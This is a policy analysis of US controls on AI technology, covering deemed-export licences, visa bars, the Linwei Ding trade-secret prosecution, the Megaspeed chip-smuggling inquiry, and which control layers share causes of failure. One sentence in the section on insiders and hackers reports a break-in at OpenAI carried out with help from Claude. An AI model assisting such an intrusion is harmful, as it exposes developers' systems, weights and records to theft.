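An employer usually needs a licence to share technology with a foreign employee only if the technology is on the Commerce Control List. The list covers much of the technology for designing and making high-performance chips, and for the machines that produce them. It has no entry for the methods of training a large language model, such as how to mix the data, keep a long run stable or set up reinforcement learning. The abandoned entry 4E091 covered model weights, not the know-how behind them, and the June 2026 order covered access to two finished models. An AI developer can therefore generally teach its training methods to a newly hired Chinese engineer without asking BIS, while a chip designer may have to wait for a licence.

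US rules for Americans who work abroad also restrict chipmaking more than AI development. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories develop or produce advanced chips. The Dutch equipment maker ASML responded by telling its American staff to stop serving customers in China. Gerald Yin, the founder of the Chinese equipment maker AMEC, later gave up his American citizenship and took Chinese citizenship. No equivalent rule stops an American from training a commercial AI model for a Chinese company.

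BIS could add training methods to the list, but the exclusion for published information would leave it little to control. DeepSeek, for example, has published the main method behind its R1 model. A new entry could cover only the methods companies keep secret, and these change every few months. BIS would also have to describe them precisely enough for companies to recognise them without revealing them.

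It would also have to license a large share of the people doing the work. More than two-thirds of the top-tier AI researchers in the United States trained abroad, according to a count by the think tank MacroPolo that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. Many of them have green cards or American citizenship and would be exempt. The rest could need a new application for every transfer between projects.

BIS says in its answers to employers that the most effective way to disclose sensitive technical information is to work "side-by-side in a laboratory" or on a production floor, which is a good reason to control know-how through people. But companies hire engineers to work side by side, so a licence strict enough to keep that information from being passed on would make an engineer much less useful.

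### Visa screening

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed in May 2020, bars some Chinese citizens from the student and exchange visas used for graduate study and research. It applies to those with past or present ties, such as funding, employment or study, to an institution that supports China's military-civil fusion policy. The government has not published a list of these institutions. Undergraduates and green-card holders are exempt. The proclamation does not cover the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, so it screens future doctoral students more closely than the experienced engineers AI companies hire.

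The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the first few months of the proclamation and refused 1,964 applications under it in the 2021 fiscal year. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had estimated in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students* (2021) that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 people a year. That is 16–27% of the Chinese students who would otherwise start graduate courses in science and engineering. The number of refusals understates the effect if students from the affected universities stop applying.

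Policy since then has moved in both directions. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications, regardless of the applicant's nationality.

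Refusing people because of their university is easy and requires no evidence about the individual, which a consular officer rarely has. But it means refusing many people for each person of real concern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officers turn away 4,000 students a year, and that one in 100 would have passed something useful to the Chinese armed forces. The policy stops those 40 people but also turns away 3,960 others. If 80% of the others would have stayed in the United States after graduating, the country loses about 3,170 scientists and engineers from each year's intake. Whether the policy is worthwhile depends on how much harm each of the 40 would have done, and nobody has a reliable figure for that.

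Many of the students who don't come to the United States study in other countries instead. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese scientists with others as relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Both changes came with more of them going to other English-speaking countries. These years came before Proclamation 10043, so the study measures the effect of growing tension, not of the visa bar. But it suggests that students the United States turns away may get a similar education in Britain, Canada or Australia, where American deemed-export rules reach only technology of American origin.

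Visa screening can also withhold less than it once did, because China now trains many of its own AI researchers. In 2025, Zegart and Johnston, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work, so they gained their training and experience without needing a visa.

### The case of Linwei Ding

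Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, committed the best-documented theft of AI know-how. Between about May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. By June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

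Google's internal controls missed this for about 19 months. The indictment alleges that Ding pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. It also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if Ding was there while he was in China. In December 2023 Ding told company investigators that he had kept nothing, and signed a statement saying so. Days later Google discovered that he had appeared in public in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets*. Google then cut off his access and reviewed its logs and camera footage. The FBI searched his home in January 2024. According to the indictment, he had already bought a one-way ticket to Beijing for that month.

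Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets and economic espionage rather than using export law. They divided the material into seven categories and brought one count of each crime per category, according to Courthouse News. Trade-secret law protects any valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so it can cover training methods that no export rule mentions. It also applies equally to Americans and permanent residents. Economic espionage carries a longer maximum sentence, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

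A jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to help the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The Justice Department had cited his application for a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote of helping China to match international levels of computing power, and said he had planned to work with two state-controlled entities. Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Ding's links were to Chinese technology companies,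 and that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. A criminal court has to make that distinction, whereas export controls apply to any company with its headquarters in China.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He was also fined $2,500, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), or $25,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The theft counts alone carried up to ten years each. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). In closing arguments, they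 had told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). He is appealing his conviction.

The government then turned to sanctions, which require no jury. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a Beijing investment firm) and three related funds under a 2023 law against trade-secret theft, according to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. The department had first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026)). The law covers foreigners who benefit from a significant theft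 and does not require proof that a state was behind it. MiraclePlus invests in many young Chinese technology companies, so other investors now have a reason to ask founders where their designs came from.

### Other prosecutions and the China Initiative

Ding's sentence was light compared with the one given to Chenguang Gong, an engineer in California who took more than 3,600 files on technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to a single count and received 46 months, according to the Department of Justice. His files had an obvious military use, while the files Ding took from Google described commercial data centres.

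Other recent cases concern chips, and not all of them involve China. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers over secrets of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process, allegedly taken to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over Samsung memory-chip technology that allegedly went to the Chinese chipmaker CXMT. The prosecutors alleged that one engineer had copied out several hundred manufacturing steps by hand, which leaves no trace in a company's download logs. Elon Musk's AI company xAI also sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had taken confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI.

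The largest American attempt to use prosecutions as a general control was the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in November 2018 to fight economic espionage. Guo, Aloe and Hao of *MIT Technology Review* compiled a database of its cases in December 2021, because the department had never published a full list. They found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, though many cases were still open. Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the law that covers both offences in Ding's indictment. A growing share accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions, which is different from stealing secrets.

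Several of those academic cases failed. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his links to a Chinese university and talent programme. He served two days in prison and six months of home confinement. In 2025 he took a post in Shenzhen, so the conviction did not keep his knowledge in the United States.

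The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then its head of national security, said he had found no bias in the cases, but that the initiative's name had created a harmful perception that prosecutors applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. Two years later he announced Ding's arrest as the work of a new strike force organised around technology instead of a country. Still, in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought Ding's case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he rejected Ding's later claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury.

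### Why know-how is hard to hold

Ding took documents, which are as easy to copy as weights, but much of what a good AI engineer knows isn't written down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser from published descriptions. The only ones that succeeded had contact with someone who had already built one, and even those builders didn't always know which details mattered. Training a large model similarly depends on judgement, for instance about whether a sudden jump in the error will correct itself or ruin the run.

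Unwritten knowledge is therefore slow to leak. A barred company has to recruit someone who has it and have that person work with its own staff for months. This may be one reason 2,000 pages did not give Ding a supercomputer, although his arrest came too early to test this. But an employer can't search a departing employee's memory, and nobody can take back a skill once the new team has learned it. As with chips, the loss grows with each departure, but each recruit can also teach others.

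Most such moves are legal. California, where many of the leading AI developers are based, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Its courts also reject the argument that someone in a similar new job will inevitably reveal the old employer's secrets. A former employee may not disclose a particular trade secret, even from memory, but may use general skill and experience. When a researcher has spent five years learning what doesn't work, it is hard to tell which of that knowledge is a trade secret and which is general experience, and even harder to prove it in court.

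Senior people do move to China in this way. Wu Yonghui left Google after 17 years and joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2025 to lead AI research. Later that year Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. None of the three American tools is designed to stop ordinary job moves like these. If either man had known controlled chip designs, export law would have forbidden him to share them in Beijing, but it does not forbid sharing training methods.

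In Britain, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has reportedly kept some departing researchers on full pay for up to a year on condition that they don't work for a competitor. The company doesn't have to decide which facts are secret or what a researcher remembers, because the wait keeps everything a researcher knows from a competitor for that time. The field changes every few months, so a year's delay removes much of that knowledge's value. The restriction applies regardless of nationality, and the company pays for it.

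### Do the controls drive researchers away?

An engineer who leaves an American company takes their knowledge with them, so a control that leads engineers to leave can cause the loss it was meant to prevent. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that this happens. It reports a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with tenured or tenure-track jobs at American universities. The survey ran from December 2021 to March 2022, during the last months of the China Initiative and the weeks after it ended.

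| Response | Share |
|---|---|
| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Have thought about leaving the country | 61% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |
| Feel unwelcome in the United States | 35% |

Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer the survey, and it is much easier to think about leaving than to do it. But 89% also said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, so the respondents had not, on the whole, given up on the country.

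Xie and colleagues tracked actual departures through the affiliations that scientists gave on their papers. The number of scientists of Chinese descent who left the United States each year rose from about 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, when about two-thirds of them went to China. The rise began before the China Initiative did, and sped up afterwards. China also spent more on research throughout the period, the number of Chinese scientists in the United States who could leave grew, and the pandemic disrupted the last two years. The figures fit the claim that the initiative drove people out, but they can't show how many would have left anyway.

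AI researchers seem more likely to stay in the United States than scientists in general. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. High pay and plentiful chips probably explain much of this. The sample leaves out students who chose never to come, and the loss of 13 leading researchers in six years could still matter to a small number of Chinese laboratories. Even so, the finding is poor evidence of a mass departure, and it suggests that ordinary attractions have kept far more AI know-how in the country than prosecutions have.

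### Whom do prosecution and screening deter?

Supporters of prosecution reply that it has to be visible to deter theft. After Ding's conviction, the US attorney in San Francisco said the jury had sent a clear message that theft of this technology would not go unpunished. Deterrence is hard to test directly because nobody can count the thefts that didn't happen. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. Ding's case is discouraging on that point, because Google caught him only after he had promoted his company in public. An engineer who kept quiet for a few more weeks might have reached Beijing, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

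Trade-secret law is a stronger deterrent for companies with foreign customers or investors to lose, since a stolen design could lead to sanctions or a court order against their products. Such a company can avoid that risk by hiring the engineer without taking the files, so the law probably shifts some know-how from copied files to the slower route of hiring people.

The protection therefore depends on what kind of know-how is leaving and how:

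| How the know-how reaches a barred party | Deemed-export licence | Visa bar of 2020 | Trade-secret law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese engineer on a work visa learns controlled chip designs | Required first | Does not apply | Applies only if the engineer misuses them |
| The same engineer learns training methods | Usually not required | Does not apply | Applies only if the engineer misuses them |
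| A graduate student comes from a university with military ties | Required for controlled technology | Refuses entry | Applies only after a theft |
| A green-card holder copies a company's files | Exempt | Exempt | Applies, if the company finds out |
| A researcher moves to Beijing with general skills | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The controls are strongest for chip designs, which export law covers at every stage, from the first conversation with a foreign colleague to a disclosure in another country. The employer's own security is the main protection for training methods. A company can limit each engineer to the parts of a project they need, record large downloads and check where files go. These measures apply to every employee regardless of nationality, and they might have exposed Ding's first uploads in 2022, well before he founded his company.

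## Which controls on AI share a cause of failure?

The controls on chips and on rented computing power are the two layers most likely to fail together. One company can buy chips and rent them out, the same sellers screen the customers, the same agency enforces both sets of rules, and a president can relax both in one announcement. The controls on model weights and know-how share fewer weaknesses with those on chips, though a political decision can affect them too. Much of the evidence concerns one Nvidia customer, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed.

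### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed used to be 7Road International, which Tom's Hardware describes as a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Megaspeed rented servers to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal, but US officials suspect that it also smuggled some of its 136,000 or more Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed denies smuggling and says it complies with US export controls (AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)). It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026)).

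Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a customer in 2023. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told two House committees in December 2026 that the review before that decision had found no red flags. Neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had raised concerns, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026). C4ADS later described that structure as a web of owners who may have ties to China.

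The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, according to a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. Inspectors reportedly found servers still sealed in their crates, according to Tom's Hardware, which took this as a possible sign that somebody meant to re-export them. Sealed crates could also mean a data centre wasn't ready.

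Grunewald recounts that Nvidia's audit in late 2025, made at the US government's request, at first failed to find about 50,000 of the chips. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that the count Nvidia gave officials of chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. If both accounts concern the same chips, the low count may explain why Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that its checks had found everything in place, because an auditor using a list that left out those chips could confirm every entry and still miss them. Nvidia said in December that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It now says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not said how many it found in those warehouses.

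It is also unclear when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Nvidia and the two departments say it was June 2025. Teter said he ordered the block in October, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Yet at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, reached Megaspeed in November 2025, according to Malaysian trade records that Stanciuc cites. Nvidia may have blocked its own sales while a server maker kept delivering.

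#### The disputed investigation

The two departments say that Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June 2025 inspection. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the *New York Times* gives Nvidia a larger role. In August 2025 Teter emailed the BIS agents on the case, writing that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for chip controls, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler then instructed them to follow the rules strictly in handling the case. Some officials still thought that the contact could taint the case, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work.

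According to the committee's summary, Teter said he asked the agents about the investigation and they replied that it would be "highly unusual" to discuss it. The accounts agree that he contacted the agents but leave open whether this changed the outcome. Prosecutors had announced no charges by December 1, 2026 (Public Trust Tracker, *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*, 2026). The Justice Department has subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness (Stanciuc, *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*, 2026). The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed in November over a "significant risk" of diversion, without asserting that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

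The case is useful evidence about shared causes of failure even if Megaspeed never smuggled a chip. Once Nvidia had approved Megaspeed, the company could rent its chips to Chinese customers or ship them to China without further approval from Nvidia, so a mistake in that one review would have opened both routes.

Other companies may also have relied on Nvidia's judgement. Megaspeed soon became an official Nvidia Cloud Partner, a status Grunewald calls a public stamp of approval. Aperia, another Singapore company, also became a partner. Its chief executive is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty. A lender or landlord that trusts partner status is relying on Nvidia's check instead of making its own.

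### One test for buyers, tenants and chip designers

Three kinds of transaction now depend on much the same check. A chip seller must find out where a buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and a data centre must find out the same about its tenants. Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, must investigate the companies that place orders. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the November 2026 rule requires all three to look for direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

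A businessman in Shanghai could set up a company with a genuine-looking registration in a country that has no licence requirement of its own. The company might pass as a buyer of servers, then as a tenant, and then as a chip designer. Once it has passed the first check, it is much more likely to pass the second, because it can show the same documents.

Foundries have already faced a similar problem. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a chip made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in a Huawei AI processor, although American rules bar Huawei from using TSMC's advanced production. TSMC had reportedly made the chip for Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei.

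The November rule reduces reliance on the headquarters test in the five countries with their own licence requirement, where only American buyers are exempt. Foundries presume at first that an advanced chip is restricted, and designers in places that need a licence now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption. The imaginary company would therefore do better to register somewhere that isn't on the list.

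A shared test can also fail because the law is confusing. In January 2025 BIS moved part of the headquarters test into a section of the regulations that the AI Diffusion Rule was rewriting. Four months later it stopped enforcing that rule's new requirements but did not withdraw the rule. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in a client alert, *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, that companies may have broken the older requirement because they did not know how much BIS had suspended.

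BIS clarified on May 31, 2026 that the headquarters test had applied throughout. By then, a year of confusion may have led companies to export Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese firms outside China, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026). Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed (Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026)). There is no public count of how many chips, if any, companies sold because of the confusion. The test governed only sales at the time, but since November it has also governed large rentals, so similar confusion today would weaken both layers.

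### Evidence that comes from the seller

BIS relies on sellers to screen customers, although a seller loses money each time it turns one away. Nvidia's review of Megaspeed doesn't prove that this incentive affected the company's judgement, but Teter's answers suggest that Nvidia set a high bar for suspicion. He told the committees that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. He also compared Nvidia's chips to laptops and pickup trucks, whose makers don't know where their products end up. Companies do sell most goods that way, but export law treats a $45,000 chip differently from a laptop.

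A careful seller can also be deceived. In one American case, a buyer named Hsu agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100 and H200 chips from the computer maker Lenovo for around $160 million, through the company Hao Global. The Wire China found no indication in court documents that Lenovo took part in the smuggling. Lenovo said it had made an ordinary domestic sale and that the customer had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Papers that satisfied Lenovo might well have satisfied a data centre too.

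The government also gets much of its information from sellers. Nvidia screened Megaspeed, supplied the sales count and carried out the audit. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether remarks by Nvidia's chief executive had misled officials and influenced their decision to license chip sales to China (Reuters, *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators*, 2026). If a seller underestimates smuggling, its own screening and the government's licensing can both become too lenient.

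Nvidia also had a part in setting the conditions for selling H200s to China. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Kessler sent Teter draft national security conditions in early 2026, and Teter shared them with Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies. Teter combined their edits and presented their position on a call between US agencies. The committee's summary describes this as Chinese military companies helping to write American security conditions. An agency has good reason to ask whether buyers can carry out a condition, but here the companies that the conditions were supposed to restrain responded through a seller that wanted the sale, and neither had an interest in pointing out a weak condition.

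### One agency with limited staff

BIS licenses chip sales, large chip rentals and deemed exports, oversees the checks by foundries, and can issue orders against individual AI models. Its few overseas officers also inspect goods unrelated to AI. Adding a new layer of control can therefore take staff away from an old one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that BIS can inspect half of all chip buyers and always catches an evader it inspects. An evader then has a 50% chance of getting through. If BIS adds inspections at an equal number of data centres on the same route but hires nobody, it can inspect only a quarter of each group, and the evader's chance of getting through rises to 56% (0.75 × 0.75). Spreading the staff makes more sense if evaders could use data centres as a separate route around the buyer inspections, or if repeated visits to the same buyers reveal little.

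Shared staff can also make one delay affect several controls. BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025 but didn't blacklist it until 17 months later. It didn't have to prove a crime to do so, since a blacklisting requires only a significant risk. The public record doesn't show whether the delay came from a lack of staff, the pause requested by Justice, or a decision by senior officials. The agency has still produced results in other cases. The two departments count 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

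Other departments can partly reduce this dependence. Representatives of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on the Entity List. Stan reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule. But BIS must still process the licences, answer companies' questions and find violations.

### One decision in Washington

A policy change can alter several layers on the same day, even if each is working well. Decisions since 2025 have both loosened and tightened controls.

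| Decision | What it changed |
|---|---|
| BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Dropped planned limits on chip sales, licences for model weights and security standards for data centres; confused the headquarters test |
| Trade truce with China, November 2025 | Suspended for a year a rule that extended blacklisting to majority-owned subsidiaries |
| H200 sales to China, announced December 2025 | Loosened the chip layer, with conditions on remote use |
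| Order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Cut off foreign access to two models, including for the company's own engineers; lifted within three weeks |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Tightened chip sales, rentals and foundry checks; deleted the licence for model weights |

The trade truce is the clearest example of a control being suspended as part of a bargain. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder for a listed company to buy through a subsidiary. Ownership checks were just as useful in November, but BIS suspended the extension that month as part of a deal in which Beijing suspended new controls on rare-earth exports. Because the blacklist covers technology as well as goods, the suspension affected both what companies shipped and how they shared know-how.

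Warnings from one part of government could in principle restrain such decisions, but in *Wyden, Colleagues Press Lutnick on Administration’s Decision*, the Office of Senator Ron Wyden complains that the administration allowed H200 sales despite warnings from its own Justice Department. Those sales started slowly, which shows that formally relaxing a control may not have an immediate effect.

BIS can change most of these controls quickly because it doesn't need a new law. It issued the November rule without prior notice or comment under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That speed helped close a gap, but a later administration could reopen it almost as fast. If there is a 10% chance each year (an invented figure) that a bargain loosens both chip and rental controls, the chance that it happens within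 five years is 41%, and better inspections would not change that.

### Insiders, cloud providers and hackers

An AI company's weights, its customers' questions and its security logs are often stored on machines run by the same cloud provider. A dishonest administrator there, or a hacker with an administrator's access, might copy the weights, read the questions and delete the logs that would show it. The provider may also be responsible for checking who rents its chips.

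A single weakness at a cloud provider can expose many of its customers. In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China used one stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including the State Department and the Commerce Department, which runs export controls. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs. An AI company can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of its logs with a different provider and by requiring two people to approve any movement of weights.

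An insider at an AI company can also get past several controls at once. The files that Linwei Ding took from Google covered chip designs, networking and the software that runs large clusters. His job gave him access to all three, so he didn't have to defeat separate controls on each.

There is weaker evidence that AI-assisted hacking is a shared cause of failure. Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI with help from Claude shows that a small team can use AI to get into a leading developer's systems. Attackers could use the same methods against customer databases, cloud accounts and the software that verifies where chips are. No single AI-assisted attack is yet publicly known to have defeated two of the layers. Such an attack can't move a server out of a warehouse, though it could alter the records that an inspector brings.

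### The layers compared

The table below shows how much of each layer a single cause could defeat. "Yes" means most of the layer, and "partly" means some of it. The entries are judgements based on the cases and rules above and do not measure how likely a failure is.

| Layer | Same intermediary | Headquarters test and seller screening | BIS staff | Political decision | Insider or cloud provider | AI-assisted hacking |
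|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Remote computing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Model weights | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Data and outputs | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| People | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

Chips and remote computing have the same entry in five of the six columns. The data layer is only partly exposed to intermediaries and faulty screening, because the resellers who pass on a model's answers are mostly different from the brokers who move servers, and AI companies do their own checks. A political decision affects every layer to some degree, but it affects weights only partly, because an AI company can keep guarding its own files whatever the government does, as Anthropic did after BIS dropped the licence requirement.

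No column has a "yes" for both chips and model weights, so controls on these two are the best candidates for layers that would fail separately.

### Which pairs come closest to independence?

Customs checks on chips and an AI company's internal security differ on all five points that matter for independence. Customs officers and the company's engineers have different employers. The engineers look at network traffic and access records, while the officers look at crates and invoices. A flaw in the company's software doesn't help a smuggler get chips through a port, and a court ruling on export licences doesn't affect the laws against hacking. Their incentives also differ, because an AI company that loses its weights loses its product, whereas a chip seller has already been paid when the chips disappear.

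This independence is valuable because a thief who wants to serve many users must get past both controls. If a thief has a 20% chance of copying the weights and an independent 30% chance of smuggling in enough chips, both invented figures, the chance of doing both is 6%. That figure is probably too low, because an organisation capable of the theft is likely to be a state or to have a state's help, and it would be better than average at smuggling. If its chance of obtaining the chips is 60%, the chance of doing both is 12%.

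Foreign prosecutors are a second check, fairly independent of American licensing. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says his country's inquiry concerns whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, so a trade bargain between Washington and Beijing would not end it. Singapore also judged the evidence for itself when it earlier questioned Megaspeed's then chief executive and released her because it found no basis for prosecution. But separate authorities still need each other's evidence. Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received only "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker.

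Some other pairs of controls are nearly independent, but combining them adds little protection. Visa screening and an AI company's account checks share almost no causes of failure, yet few evaders have to pass both. A distiller in Beijing, for example, doesn't need a visa to buy access through a reseller.

### When one control exposes a failure in another

Controls that share a subject can also help the defender, because records collected for one may reveal a breach of another. Bloomberg raised doubts about Megaspeed partly by comparing the hardware it imported with the capacity of its data centres. BIS could now make that comparison routinely. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 136,000 chips need about 272 megawatts. An operator that bought that many and sought a rental licence for a 100-megawatt site would have to explain where the rest were. The comparison works only if BIS gets the chip count from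 sellers and the capacity from someone else, such as the electricity company.

A refused inspection is also a useful warning, but only if others hear about it. Megaspeed refused Nvidia access to its Malaysian sites, and Nvidia blocked sales in response. Teter told the committees that Nvidia did not inform the US government of the block. He also indicated that Nvidia may not have told the server makers that supply Southeast Asia about a sales block. If the server makers had known in 2025, they could have held back the GB300s that reached Malaysia in November. Nvidia could have passed on the warning without sharing its whole customer file, and the server makers could have kept their own checks.

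Companies can also uncover old failures while fixing a new one. BIS's May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test pointed companies to its procedure for reporting their own violations, and Greenberg Traurig advises exporters to review recent sales and how they take on customers. A seller that traces a buyer's parent company in such a review may find that the same parent owns one of its data-centre customers. The seller has less reason to report this if it expects a heavy fine, so how much these reviews help enforcement depends on how leniently BIS treats companies that come forward.

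Failures in the chip layer have prompted repairs elsewhere. In March 2026, after the Super Micro indictment, a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) urged the Commerce Department to pause or reconsider active licences for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. Eight months later, BIS introduced the remote-access rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive. A dispute that began with suspected smuggling thus helped produce a control on renting chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore, but not to Vietnam, one of the countries through which C4ADS had traced shipments of restricted chips.

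## Must the controls be leak-proof, or are delay and cost enough?

People have got past American controls by smuggling hardware, distilling models and renting capacity in foreign data centres. Whether a leak defeats a control depends on the government's aim. If the aim is denial, the barred party must never get the technology, or at least not in the years that matter. If it is delay, the barred party may get the technology, but later than others. If it is only to raise the cost, even prompt access is acceptable as long as the barred party pays more and can therefore afford less. A single smuggled server defeats denial if one server is enough for the buyer's purpose. It hardly affects delay, and the smuggler's mark-up is an intended result of a policy of raising costs.

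American officials have described the aim of the controls in different ways. In September 2022, a few weeks before the first chip controls, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That is a policy of delay, though he didn't say how long the delay should be. In December 2024 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who had run the controls, called trying to hold China back a "fool's errand" and put more weight on investment at home.

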